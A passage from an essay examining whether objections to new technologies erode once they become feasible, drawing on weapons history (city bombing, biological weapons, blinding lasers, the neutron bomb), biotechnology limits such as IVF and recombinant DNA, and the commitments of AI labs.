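2. It would be worse for the Soviet Union to have it first.
3. An American bomb would prevent that harm, or most of it.
4. So American scientists should help to build one.

Technical news bears mainly on the first step, which by itself gives nobody a duty to act. The second step is a moral and political judgment, and the third is a claim about strategy that the advisers of 1949 rejected. Someone who says "it will be built, so we should build it" has jumped from the first step to the fourth, skipping the two that an objector would want to dispute. The omission is easy to miss because many people who make it believe the missing steps and would defend them if asked.

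Albert Einstein and Victor Weisskopf rejected the whole approach. They thought that because only scientists could build these weapons, scientists had a special responsibility to oppose the next one. A premise of their argument is that weapons get built because people with the right knowledge agree to build them, which the abstract form of Teller's argument roughly contradicts.

The hydrogen bomb is a better example of the imperative than of momentum. Galison and Bernstein found that industry stayed out of the debate, that the weapons laboratories had little institutional influence on it, and that even the armed forces did not seem to lobby very hard before Truman decided. There was not yet a large hydrogen bomb programme with factories and careers that depended on it. However, they write that the wartime atomic bomb project had taken on "a larger momentum", since scientists who had joined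 out of fear of Nazi Germany were soon recommending more powerful weapons for after the war.

### Whether momentum needs believers

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie questioned whether technologies follow natural paths. He studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles, which became steadily more accurate, as if engineers were simply finding out what was possible. According to Hughes's summary of an early version of the work, Charles Stark Draper's laboratory pursued maximum accuracy partly because it was good at solving accuracy problems, even though this sometimes made the systems less reliable and more expensive. Other laboratories and manufacturers, working with government agencies, put reliability and cost first, so there was more than one way for missiles to improve.

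In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), MacKenzie argued that a technical trajectory works like a self-fulfilling prophecy. People expect a technology to keep improving in a certain direction, so they fund the work, the technology improves, and they expect more. If enough of them stopped expecting improvement, the funding and the progress would stop.

This is a serious objection to the imperative, since it implies that a technology gets built partly because people say it will be. It is less of a problem for Hughes, who always counted investors and engineers as part of the system. It does show that "momentum" is a slightly misleading word, because a technical system, unlike a moving body, needs people to keep paying for it, as Leuna needed the guarantee of 1933. An executive who tells investors that a technology is inevitable also gives them a reason to fund it. By the same reasoning, a credible refusal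 by a leading company could slow a technology by more than that company's own share of the work.

MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi went further in 1995 and argued that people could, in a sense, uninvent nuclear weapons. They interviewed American weapons designers and concluded that weapons design depends on tacit knowledge, judgment that people learn by practice and can't fully write down. If designers stopped designing and testing, and retired without training successors, much of the skill would be lost. A later generation would still know the physics but would have to redo a good deal of the work. Their argument is the best reason to doubt the common claim that a technology can't be undone once it has been invented.

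AI is probably a harder case, because a trained model is a file and anyone who has a copy can run it without the people who made it. Building a more capable model, however, takes experienced staff and a great deal of computing power, and the experience could fade if nobody used it. A company that stopped training new models might therefore find it hard to resume after ten years, but the models it had already released would be as usable as ever.

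### What the theory predicts for AI companies

If Hughes's theory applies to frontier labs, their commitments should weaken as their data centres, revenue and staff grow, even in a year without a breakthrough. The labs are making the kind of investment he had in mind. In November 2025 Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year. He expected annualized revenue of a little over $20 billion by the end of 2025. Some of the $1.4 trillion was only planned, and a company can still cancel a data centre it hasn't started building. But it has to find the money for computing power it has already contracted to buy.

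Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab has fixed costs of $1 billion a year for computing and staff. If it keeps a promise to stop work for three months, it spends $250 million without developing a new product. Once its fixed costs have grown to $40 billion a year, the same pause costs $10 billion. The promise then looks much less attractive, even if nobody at the lab has changed their mind about the danger. The real loss would be smaller, because the lab could use idle computers to run its existing models for customers.

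The hydrogenation case suggests that the prediction needs a correction. IG Farben turned to the Nazi state because it had built a large plant and could not sell enough petrol at a profit. The size of a lab may therefore matter less than the gap between its committed spending and its revenue. A lab with expensive data centres and disappointing sales would be under pressure to accept customers or uses it had once refused. Growth in revenue could even help a lab keep a promise, because a lab with high revenue and modest fixed costs can afford to turn customers away.

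Some commitments should also be more vulnerable than others. A lab that refuses to sell to armed forces is turning down buyers for a model it already has, and could easily reverse that decision. A lab that refuses to build a specialised product that would need different staff and equipment has much less reason to reconsider. Sperry's manufacturers rejected new products for much the same reason.

The effect of a larger staff is harder to predict. More employees means more people whose skills and savings depend on the company, but also more people who might object. The staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* show that a worry can remain common while the labs grow. They appealed to the government, as one would expect if they doubted that their employers could stop alone. That doubt could come from competition, which the statement stresses, or from momentum.

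Several findings would count against the prediction. If labs kept costly promises while their spending multiplied, momentum would be weaker than Hughes's theory implies. OpenAI's pause in training in September 2026 may be a small example, if the pause cost as much as the company says. If small, new labs dropped their promises as readily as large ones, size could not be the explanation. And if promises tended to weaken within weeks of a technical advance, regardless of changes in spending, feasibility would be the more likely explanation.

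Spending, capabilities and competition have all grown together, so comparing one year with another can't separate their effects. A better test would compare promises that the same lab made at about the same time, some of which would leave expensive computers idle if kept and some of which would not. A slump in AI investment would reveal even more, because the models would work as well as before. An explanation based on feasibility therefore gives no reason to expect promises to change, while Hughes's theory suggests that labs with finished data centres and too few customers would loosen theirs.

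## Other weapons: objections that fell and renunciations that held

In 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the United States' biological weapons programme by announcing his decision to stop it. The programme had run for more than 25 years and had laboratories, a production plant, a stockpile and staff whose careers depended on the work, so if Hughes was right, it should have been hard to stop.

His decision and three other cases help separate the effects of feasibility from those of war and rivalry, which is hard to do with the hydrogen bomb.

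| Case | Main reason given for restraint | Feasibility at the time | Outcome | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City bombing, 1939–45 | It would kill vast numbers of people who had no part in the war | Bombers could hit cities but seldom hit factories | Britain and the United States destroyed dozens of cities | A desperate war, German attacks and the failure of precision bombing |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Their effects might be uncontrollable | The United States had tested and stockpiled them | The United States gave them up, but the Soviet Union secretly kept going | Their low value to a nuclear power, and a wish to discourage other countries |
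| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Blinding people deliberately is cruel | Two models were about to go on sale | A treaty banned their use and transfer | Fear that they would spread, and wording that protected other lasers |
| Neutron bomb, 1978–81 | It might make nuclear war easier to start | The United States was ready to produce it | Carter deferred it, Reagan had it assembled, and neither deployed it in Europe | Carter's doubts about using it, and reluctant allies |

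### City bombing

On 1 September 1939, the day Germany invaded Poland, President Franklin Roosevelt asked every government that might join the war to promise not to bomb civilians or unfortified cities from the air. Roosevelt (1939), in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, called such bombing "inhuman barbarism" and warned that it would kill hundreds of thousands of people who had no responsibility for the war. He wanted each government to declare that its forces would "under no circumstances" carry out such bombing, on the understanding that all its opponents kept to the same rules.

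The French government answered within hours, according to the American ambassador's telegram, *The Ambassador in France (Bullitt) to the Secretary of State* (1939). The State Department (1939) then acknowledged a joint British and French declaration of "a firm desire to spare the civilian population". On 18 September, in his *Message to the President of Poland on Bombing of Civilians* (1939), Roosevelt said he was shocked by reports that German aircraft had killed or wounded thousands in towns of little military importance. That December, in a *Statement Discouraging the Sale of Airplanes to Belligerents Who Bomb Civilians* (1939), he asked American manufacturers to bear such attacks in mind before selling aircraft to the countries responsible.

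Germany had therefore released its opponents from their promise within three weeks. Britain did not act on this at once, and its bombers spent most of the first eight months dropping leaflets and attacking ships. In May 1940, as the German army was breaking through in France and after a German raid had left the centre of Rotterdam in ruins, the British cabinet allowed attacks on industry inside Germany. German bombing killed more than 40,000 British civilians over the following year.

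Britain moved from bombing factories to bombing whole cities in large part because its crews could rarely find a factory at night. They flew at night because bombers suffered heavy losses by day. In 1941 the Butt Report, an official study of aerial photographs, found that only about a third of the crews who thought they had attacked their target had come within five miles of it. They could still hit a city, and in February 1942 the Air Ministry told Bomber Command to concentrate on the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers. Bomber Command's raids on Hamburg in July 1943 killed nearly 40,000 people.

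American commanders held on to the idea of precise daylight bombing longer than the British, though in cloudy weather over Germany their bombing was often not much more accurate than Britain's. Against Japan, their high-altitude raids on aircraft factories failed in cloud and extremely strong winds. General Curtis LeMay switched to low-level night attacks with firebombs, and on the night of 9 March 1945 his aircraft burned much of Tokyo and killed about 100,000 people.

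This is almost the reverse of what Oppenheimer described. The commanders' preferred method did not work, so they turned to the one they had condemned. Capability still mattered, because no air force in 1939 could have destroyed a large city in one night. The US Army had also tested firebombs on replicas of German and Japanese houses in 1943, well before precision bombing of Japan failed, so that failure can't be the whole explanation. Retaliation explains the British campaign better than the American one, since Japan could do almost nothing to American cities by 1945.

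The promise lapsed because its written condition had failed. But Roosevelt had asked for it because the victims would have no responsibility for the war. That reason applied to the children of Tokyo as much as to those of Warsaw, regardless of what their governments did. The war probably did more to weaken this objection than the aircraft did. Britain's bombers could reach German cities in September 1939, but Britain did not bomb them until it was losing.

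### Biological weapons

In his *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), Nixon said that germ warfare had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. He renounced every form of it, including weapons meant only to incapacitate, and asked the Defense Department how to dispose of the stockpile, which the United States destroyed over the next three years.

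This was a commitment to give up weapons that worked. The arms control specialist Jonathan Tucker calls the stated reasons for it "demonstrably false" in *Biological warfare*, his review of Ed Regis's history of the American programme for Issues in Science and Technology. Large field trials had shown the weapons to be fairly predictable, and none of the diseases in the arsenal spread from person to person, so they could not have started the epidemics Nixon warned about.

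If he is right, the renunciation held even though its public justification was poor. Tucker thinks it likely that American planners feared poorer countries would acquire germ weapons as a cheap answer to nuclear ones, and that Nixon wanted to mislead those countries into thinking the weapons were not worth having. The Vietnam War may have been another motive, since the United States faced criticism for using herbicides and tear gas there. The secret order behind the announcement, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), fits this suggestion. It exempted herbicides and riot control agents from the new limits and kept chemical weapons for retaliation. A six-month government review had concluded that biological weapons gave the country no compelling military advantage.

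Nixon could have found the weapons both repugnant and easy to give up, so his decision was not necessarily cynical. But it is weak evidence of what he would have done if the generals had thought the weapons indispensable.

The renunciation helped bring about the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, the first treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction. The treaty had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union, one of its three depositary governments, secretly expanded its own weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the Soviet authorities blamed bad meat. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted in 1992 that the Soviet programme had violated the treaty.

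Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet programme who later moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement. They were wrong, but they would have had trouble finding out, because Nixon's order allowed research into offensive aspects of biological weapons where this was necessary to design defences, and to outsiders such work can look much like preparation for an attack. This misunderstanding is still too generous an explanation for the violation, since the Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928 and had signed a promise to stop.

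Regis considers Nixon's decision naive because the Soviet Union cheated. Tucker thinks this is too harsh and argues that many more countries would probably have pursued the weapons if the United States had kept its own. His argument is reasonable, but it depends on guessing what those countries would have done.

### Blinding lasers

In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland proposed that an international Red Cross conference declare it illegal to use lasers against people. Hardly anyone was interested. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) reports that a few countries that wanted such weapons opposed the idea, and most of the others thought the weapons were science fiction. Louise Doswald-Beck took part in the negotiations as a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which campaigned for a ban.

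The ICRC held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. Opponents of a ban on blinding lasers argued that blinding a soldier was better than killing him, so the third meeting compared blindness with other battlefield injuries. Many officials also struggled to accept any limits on what could be done to enemy soldiers in combat. They readily accepted that armies should protect civilians, but lasers could be aimed at one person and did not kill.

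In 1995, Norinco, a Chinese company, advertised a portable laser at an arms fair, and its sales leaflet listed injuring the eyes of enemy soldiers as a major use. The US Army was also about to buy a rifle-mounted laser. Its official purpose was to counter optical equipment, but it could permanently blind someone up to a kilometre away. Doswald-Beck writes that these products helped the campaign because ministries could no longer assume that the problem was distant or nonexistent.

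The objection gained support, rather than losing it, once people could see the weapon in a catalogue. It had been weak while the weapon seemed impossible, because people saw no need to bother objecting. Something similar may have happened to Hinton, whose worries grew as AI improved.

The American government changed its position late. In January 1995 its delegation was the only one to oppose a treaty on blinding lasers. In May, Human Rights Watch published a report on American laser programmes, and in July 51 members of Congress wrote to the Defense Secretary, William Perry. On 1 September Perry announced that the Pentagon prohibited lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently and supported negotiations to ban their use. The countries at the review conference in Vienna adopted the treaty, known as Protocol IV, on 13 October. By then the Army had cancelled its rifle laser.

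Armed forces gave up rather little by accepting the ban. They used lasers every day to measure distances and guide weapons, and Perry called them "absolutely vital". The treaty protects these uses and does not cover blindness they cause incidentally. It also does not ban production. Ten countries wanted it to, but four objected that a production ban would require inspections, which there was no time to negotiate. The wording of the central prohibition came largely from Perry's announcement.

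Fear that blinding lasers would spread also helped get them banned. They were small, and the ICRC expected them to cost no more than an ordinary rifle. *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 Human Rights Watch paper urging a similar ban on autonomous weapons, cites the experts' estimate that rich countries would have had the lasers to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most. According to the paper, this helped persuade militaries that they would be better off if nobody had them. Helping to ban the lasers could make American soldiers less likely to face them, whereas having its own would not have helped the United States protect anyone's eyes.

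Campaigners often describe the protocol as a ban on a weapon that nobody had used, which is nearly true. In the early 1980s, Britain had put a laser capable of blinding on some of its warships. Ratnasabapathy (1995), in *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now*, also reported the ICRC's account of an American soldier who lost his sight to a flash from an Iraqi bunker in 1991. But no army relied on the weapons and no industry depended on selling them, which must have made it easier to stop. Twenty countries had to accept the protocol before it could take effect, and the Acronym Institute recorded Hungary as the twentieth.

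### The neutron bomb

A neutron bomb is a small hydrogen bomb that releases more of its energy as radiation and less as blast. American planners wanted it to stop Soviet tanks in West Germany, because it would kill the crews and do less damage to the surrounding towns. American physicists had thought of it in 1958, but few people had heard of it until June 1977, when the Washington Post reported that the federal budget included money for a "neutron killer warhead".

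The best argument against the weapon was that it was too usable. Herbert Scoville, a former deputy director of the CIA, wrote in the New York Times that its limited destructiveness made it more believable that NATO would use nuclear weapons first, and so weakened the barrier between conventional and nuclear war. Edward Teller replied in the same issue that the weapon would deter an invasion, and that the United States could promise to use it only on friendly territory that an enemy had already entered. Better engineering could not have answered Scoville's objection, because the objection gets stronger as the weapon gets more practical.

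President Jimmy Carter's decision in April 1978 to defer production of neutron weapons gave up less than the headlines suggested. In *Enhanced Radiation Weapons Statement by the President*, Carter (1978) said that the final decision would depend partly on Soviet restraint. Meanwhile, he told the Defense Department to modernise the missile and artillery warheads so that the neutron components could be installed later.

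Historians have usually explained Carter's deferral of the neutron bomb by his moral qualms or by European governments' reluctance to have it on their soil. Viola (2015), in *The Neutron Bomb in America, 1975-1981*, uses newly declassified documents to reject both explanations. Carter had said publicly that the neutron bomb was no "more wicked" than other nuclear weapons. He concluded that it had little military use because firing any nuclear weapon at a column of tanks might lead to an all-out exchange. Viola also found that the United States began making the parts under Carter and stopped short only of assembling them. In March 1980 Carter told the Bavarian premier, Franz Josef Strauss, "we are still building the neutron bomb".

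Viola is convincing about production but goes too far in dismissing the Europeans. He quotes Carter as telling his national security adviser, four months after the deferral, that he would produce and deploy the weapon if Europeans committed to accepting it. They had given Carter reason to doubt that they would. The Press' *Carter says neutron delay test of Kremlin* (1978) reported that the Dutch parliament had formally barred the weapon from the Netherlands that March. It is also odd to treat fear of escalation as purely practical, since someone who refuses a weapon because it could start a nuclear war has a moral reason as well as a military one.

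President Ronald Reagan ordered the warheads assembled in August 1981 and kept them in the United States. The bomb had been feasible throughout, so feasibility can't explain the change. Scoville's objection still applied, but Reagan regarded the bomb as a defensive weapon that would strengthen deterrence, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had made the decision easier to defend at home. This is mostly replacement, in the terms used earlier, since a new president with different views had taken office, though Carter's own position had been hardening too.

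Ten years later the United States gave up the weapon because hardly anyone still expected Soviet tanks to drive into West Germany, not because of the argument about it. In September 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range missiles, including the neutron weapons.

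### Whether governments give up only what they do not need

In all four cases, someone could make the weapon or was close to it. One objection failed, two renunciations held (apart from the Soviet violation), and Carter's deferral was somewhere in between. Feasibility alone is therefore not enough to defeat an objection. It may still make failure more likely, but four well-known cases are too few to measure that effect.

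Governments may simply give up weapons they don't need, and these cases fit that explanation uncomfortably well. Nixon had nuclear weapons and did not need biological ones, armies kept all the lasers they cared about, and the neutron bomb was retired once the tanks it was meant to stop were gone. Britain gave up its objection to bombing civilians in 1942, when it believed it had no other way of striking at Germany.

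The Soviet Union is the main difficulty for this view. In 1972 it also had a huge nuclear arsenal and at least as little obvious need for biological weapons as the United States, yet it built a bigger programme while the United States destroyed its stockpile. A sceptic can reply, probably correctly, that Soviet leaders saw their needs differently. But "need" is then no longer a fact about a country's military position that one could check in advance. If the only evidence that a government needed a weapon is that it kept it, the claim can't be tested and doesn't explain why governments keep some weapons and give up others.

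The political scientists Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald have argued that moral prohibitions help determine what armies think they need. Many new weapons are awkward at first, and armies make them useful by training with them and planning around them. Price, who studied chemical weapons, argues that officers who regard gas as illegitimate do less of this and then find, correctly, that gas is not much use to them. On this account, a lack of need can result from the objection, so it isn't always an alternative explanation for why a weapon was renounced.

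Tannenwald studied why the United States has not used nuclear weapons since 1945. She found that a sense that such weapons were unacceptable increasingly shaped what American leaders would consider. The usual explanation, fear of retaliation, works less well for opponents who had no nuclear weapons, such as North Vietnam. A critic can point out that North Vietnam was backed by nuclear-armed states and offered few good targets, and that American leaders worried about setting a precedent. Tannenwald does not deny that such calculations mattered, but she argues that they can't account for the whole record.

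Biological weapons have produced a similar dispute. Regis believes that countries have avoided them because they are slow and invisible, and so cannot frighten an enemy into surrender. Tucker replies in Issues in Science and Technology that a silent, invisible weapon might be more frightening, and that soldiers in the 1991 Gulf War reported the threat of an Iraqi germ attack as among their worst sources of stress. He gives more weight to an old revulsion against poison and disease, but that revulsion did not stop Japan from spreading plague in Chinese towns in 1940.

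The laser case modestly supports Price and Tannenwald. Because the protocol makes an exception for lasers that attack optical equipment, the US Army could have argued that its rifle laser was legal. The Pentagon cancelled it anyway, saying it wanted to take a lead in "swearing off" lasers intended to blind people. Doswald-Beck noticed that governments were following the spirit of the ban more closely than its text. She was writing only a few months afterwards, while the subject was still getting a lot of attention, but twenty years later Human Rights Watch could still say that nobody had used the banned weapons in war.

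Taboos may also need time to take hold, or at least some legal backing. Governments loudly condemned the bombing of civilians in 1939, but they had never adopted the air warfare rules that lawyers drafted at The Hague in 1923. The prohibition rested on recent promises, which each government had made on the condition that the others did the same. Military planners on all sides had spent the previous twenty years thinking about how to bomb cities, so on Price's account it isn't surprising that they found a use for such bombing.

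### What nuclear history can teach about AI

Researchers often turn to nuclear weapons for lessons about AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that make this comparison. Critics of the comparison stress that AI is a general-purpose technology made mostly by private companies, and that software is much harder to detect than uranium. Hatz accepts these differences but thinks the comparison is still useful, partly because it helps to know when a policy that worked for nuclear weapons would fail for AI, and partly because the bold proposals of the 1940s make it easier to discuss bold ones now.

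That defence works well for people designing policies. It is less useful for predicting whether a lab's objections will last, because a prediction requires the cases to be alike in whatever made the objections hold or fail. In works Hatz reviewed, Toby Ord warns that nobody can observe what would have happened without a given decision, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the early attempt to control atomic energy is a single case whose surviving records may be biased. Studying biological and laser weapons alongside the hydrogen bomb reduces the reliance on a single case, but all of these are weapons, and governments made the decisions about them.

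Money is one difference that seems likely to matter. Nixon gave up a programme that cost the government money and earned it nothing. A lab that withholds a model gives up income it may need to pay for its computers. The closer parallel is probably Lockheed Sanders, which had developed the Army's rifle laser and hoped for a production contract, but cancelling the laser was not the company's decision.

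Countries could also ban blinding lasers without restricting other lasers, because a weapon "specifically designed" to blind people is a distinct product. Delegates still argued over the word "specifically". The French delegation took it to mean "exclusively", which would have exempted any laser with a second purpose, so the final text covers weapons even if blinding is only one of their combat functions. A general AI model may be able to help with both crime and schoolwork even though nobody designed it for either. A company can forbid the criminal use, but to avoid creating the capability at all, it may have to give up many capabilities it wants. The laser ban is therefore a closer parallel to objections to particular uses of AI than to objections to building more capable models.

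The Soviet violation is a warning against any international agreement on AI without inspections. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide halt led by the United States and China, and assumes that neither would trust the other's word. Inspectors would track AI chips and check what people used them for, and anyone with more than a small cluster of chips would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The Biological Weapons Convention had no comparable checks. The plan depends on large-scale AI training continuing to need thousands of specialised chips. The paper acknowledges that advances in AI could make the plan less effective and that governments are not yet willing to adopt it.

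## Biotechnology: ethical limits that moved and limits that stayed

People sometimes change their moral views because a new technology has taught them something, which philosophers call techno-moral change. This is a serious reply to the claim that objections erode, because an objection that weakens when a capability arrives may not have been a good one. Biotechnology is a useful test of this reply because scientists and governments have often set ethical limits in advance and later found that the limits blocked work they wanted to do.

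### Changing one's mind for good reasons

The standard example is the contraceptive pill, which the Dutch philosopher Tsjalling Swierstra credits with changing sexual morality. One old argument against sex outside marriage was that it could produce a child nobody was ready to raise. The pill made that much less likely, so people who had relied on the argument had a good reason to soften their objection, which is revision in the terms used earlier. The pill gave people who objected on religious grounds no such reason, and many of them did not change their minds.

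Ibo van de Poel lists other claims of this kind. Mechanical ventilators and organ transplants led doctors to the idea of "brain death", and laptops are supposed to have moved Ethiopian children's values towards gender equality. John Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra classify the ways such changes can happen. A technology can give people new options, make a choice more or less burdensome, or change how they see a situation. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, a reply to their work, adds that some of the effect comes through moral concepts. For example, the moral implications of "reproductive autonomy" became definite only as doctors acquired new techniques that people could make choices about.

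Technology does not always loosen a moral view. *How Technology Alters Morality and Why It Matters* describes a dispute in which some people think surveillance has made privacy nearly obsolete and others think privacy is now more precious than ever. Frank, Hermann and colleagues found in four historical cases that technology can stabilise a moral system as well as upset it. Technology can also give people new things to worry about. Swierstra argues that if nanotechnology lets us manipulate nature from the atom upwards, we will have to take care of the whole earth.

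This complicates the test of stated reasons. *Identifying the normative challenges posed by technology's 'soft' impacts* (2015) argues that many effects of technology are morally ambiguous, largely because of techno-moral change. If a technology alters the standards people use to judge it, they may come to approve of it for reasons they would once have rejected. The test uses the objectors' original reasons, so it will count some of these changes as erosion even when the new view is better. Someone who opposed a treatment as unnatural, and later decided that naturalness doesn't matter morally, may well be right. But if they decided this only because the treatment worked, their original objection remains unanswered.

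### In vitro fertilisation

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) means fertilising an egg in a laboratory dish and placing the embryo in a woman's uterus. The British physiologist Robert Edwards and the gynaecologist Patrick Steptoe worked on it for about ten years before Lesley Brown gave birth to Louise, the first baby conceived this way, in July 1978.

Leon Kass, an American physician and biochemist who became an ethicist, objected to IVF in the New England Journal of Medicine in 1971. He argued that the only way to find out whether IVF harmed children was to try it on children, who could not consent to the risk. He wanted doctors to stop trying to produce babies this way until animal studies had shown that it was safe. He also doubted that safety would be enough, because he thought IVF was a large step towards controlling human reproduction in general.

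After Louise Brown's birth, Kass wrote a paper for the Ethics Advisory Board, which was advising the American government on whether to fund IVF research. The paper appears in the board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979). On balance he was still against the research, "though less intensely so". He could not decide whether he had revised his view because he understood the subject better, or whether his objection had eroded through "greater callousness or the contempt of familiarity".

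His paper gives a partial answer. He had come to accept more risk to the child. Society lets couples who carry genetic diseases have children, he argued, so it would be unfair to hold infertile couples to a stricter standard than the risks of ordinary conception. He also argued that losing some embryos while trying to have a child was not disrespectful, because more than half of all fertilised eggs fail naturally. These are real reasons, so this part of the change looks like revision. However, he still thought animal studies had been too small to show whether IVF met even his relaxed standard.

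Kass also wrote, less convincingly, that legal abortion and changes in family life were already challenging the values he cared about, perhaps more powerfully than IVF would. This may explain why he felt less strongly, but it does not answer his objection, since values already under pressure may need more protection. It also has nothing to do with whether IVF worked. He still opposed surrogate pregnancy, donating embryos to other couples, and creating embryos for research.

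Other objectors continued to oppose IVF. The Princeton theologian Paul Ramsey, who had attacked it in a medical journal in 1972, thought nobody should allow it and set out his case in *On In Vitro Fertilization*, which Americans United for Life reissued in 2021. The Vatican restated its opposition in 1987, according to Religion Online's *The Religious Response to Reproductive Technology*, when thousands of healthy IVF children were already alive. In August 1978, 56 percent of American Catholics had already told Gallup that they favoured the procedure. A published principle can therefore stay the same for decades while many of the people it applies to disagree with it.

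Much of the argument over whether feasibility changed public opinion relies on two polls. Reason's *From Yuck to Yippee* describes a swift reversal. In 1969 a Harris poll found that most Americans thought producing test-tube babies was "against God's will", but a month after Louise Brown's birth 60 percent approved of IVF. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Happy Birthday Louise* calls this an attempt to rewrite history. It argues that the public approved of IVF from the start, and that commentators use the supposed turnaround to predict that people will get used to cloning and "designer babies" too.

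Neither side can prove its case from these figures. The 1978 pollsters told people how IVF worked and that it would let a husband and wife have a child they could not otherwise have. People are likely to answer a question about God's will differently, so the gap between the two results does not measure how many people changed their minds. The 1978 poll was also taken after the birth, so it cannot show what people thought the month before. It does show that the approval was more than politeness, because 53 percent said they would use IVF themselves if they needed it (Kiefer, *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization*, 2003).

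A Harris poll of 1,501 American women, taken within days of the birth and reprinted by the Ethics Advisory Board, is more informative because it covered reasons and conditions. Fifty-two percent of the women approved of the procedure, 24 percent disapproved and 24 percent were unsure, but 63 percent wanted to prohibit it until further tests had shown its effect on birth defects. Among those who disapproved, the most common reason was that the procedure was unnatural, given by 47 percent.

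The birth of a healthy baby through IVF was some evidence about the risk of birth defects, and more than a million IVF births had followed by 2003. Later studies have found somewhat higher rates of premature birth and some other problems, but far less harm than early critics feared. People who had objected because of the risk to children therefore had good reason to stop, but this evidence had no bearing on the objection that IVF was unnatural.

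Some of the later growth in support for IVF may have come from older, less supportive generations dying rather than from anyone changing their mind. In 1978, 71 percent of Americans under 30 favoured IVF, compared with 47 percent of those aged 50 and over. The same effect could account for some of the increase in Australia, where *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* reports that support for IVF for infertile married couples rose from 77 percent in 1981 to 86 percent in 2001.

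The objection to the loss of embryos in IVF is still unresolved. André Hellegers and Richard McCormick, both at Georgetown University, pointed out that Edwards and Steptoe had lost about 200 embryos before they succeeded. They warned that the question of what an embryo is worth could not be "decreed out of existence by simply going ahead". The ethicist LeRoy Walters suggested that better technique, such as fertilising only one egg at a time, might reduce the problem. Instead, clinics came to create spare embryos and freeze them. In 2024, Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos* found that 82 percent of Americans thought IVF morally acceptable, but only 49 percent thought it moral to destroy the frozen embryos it produces.

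Kass's 1971 argument has also survived in a sense. He said that doctors were not entitled to run the experiment that would show whether IVF was safe. They ran it, and the good outcome shows that they were right about the risk, or lucky, but not that they were entitled to take it on a child's behalf.

### When a limit starts to matter

IVF had many opponents, but its supporters had never agreed to a limit. In the five cases below, scientists or governments did agree on one. The dates in the table show how long people could keep each limit without giving anything up.

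| Limit | When people set it | When it first got in someone's way | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments | 1974 | At once | Safety rules took its place in 1975 and 1976, and the US government loosened them from 1979 |
| No growing of human embryos beyond 14 days | 1979 to 1990 | 2016 | An international scientific society relaxed its guidelines in 2021 |
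| No heritable genome editing | Widely accepted for decades, restated in 2015 | About 2015 | American advisers softened it in 2017, and a Chinese scientist broke it in 2018 |
| No cloning of human babies | Mostly from 1997 | Arguably 2018 | It has held |
| No mirror life | 2024 | Not yet for a whole organism | Scientists began to argue over where the limit should start |

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off some of these experiments, which might accidentally create dangerous microbes. The signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed a key part of the technique the year before. They were putting off work they could already do and badly wanted to do, which is the opposite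 of what Oppenheimer would have predicted.

The letter asked for a delay only until scientists had assessed the hazards better or found ways to contain them. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar, California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the estimated risk, but that the most dangerous experiments should still wait. That ended the moratorium. The scientists were generous in deciding that its condition had been met, because they were relying partly on specially weakened bacteria that nobody had yet produced.

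The loosening of the safety rules is harder to classify. The US National Institutes of Health issued strict rules in 1976, started to loosen them in 1979, and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. Biologists said they had overestimated the danger. Experts who met in 1977 concluded that the standard laboratory bacterium was very unlikely to turn into an epidemic strain by accident. This conclusion addressed one of the main fears of 1974 and came before the rules changed, as one would expect in a case of revision. James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, signed the letter but soon said publicly that it had been a mistake.

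The historian Susan Wright thought commerce mattered as well as evidence. In *Molecular Politics* (1994), her study of American and British policy between 1972 and 1982, she argued that the expert meetings had concentrated on epidemics and paid less attention to other dangers, such as the risk to laboratory workers, and that their published conclusions sounded more unanimous than the discussions had been. Meanwhile, the technique had become valuable. Boyer had helped found Genentech in 1976, universities hoped for patent income, and officials worried that strict rules would drive the new industry abroad.

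If Wright's account is correct, new evidence answered the fear of an epidemic, and money and competition helped push the other fears aside. Feasibility contributed by attracting the investment that created an industry, not by changing what scientists thought was dangerous. Berg drew a similar lesson in 2008, writing that scientists should discuss such risks with the public early, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated a field. Fifty years of largely safe use support the decision to relax the rules, though the people who made it could not have known the outcome.

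### The 14-day limit

In 1979 the Ethics Advisory Board proposed that researchers keep human embryos alive in the laboratory for no more than 14 days. A British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended the same limit in 1984, Parliament made it law in 1990, and many other countries adopted it. At about 14 days a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, after which the embryo can no longer split into twins, so some people regard this as the point when a definite individual exists. Warnock's committee also wanted a limit that was precise enough to enforce and would reassure a worried public.

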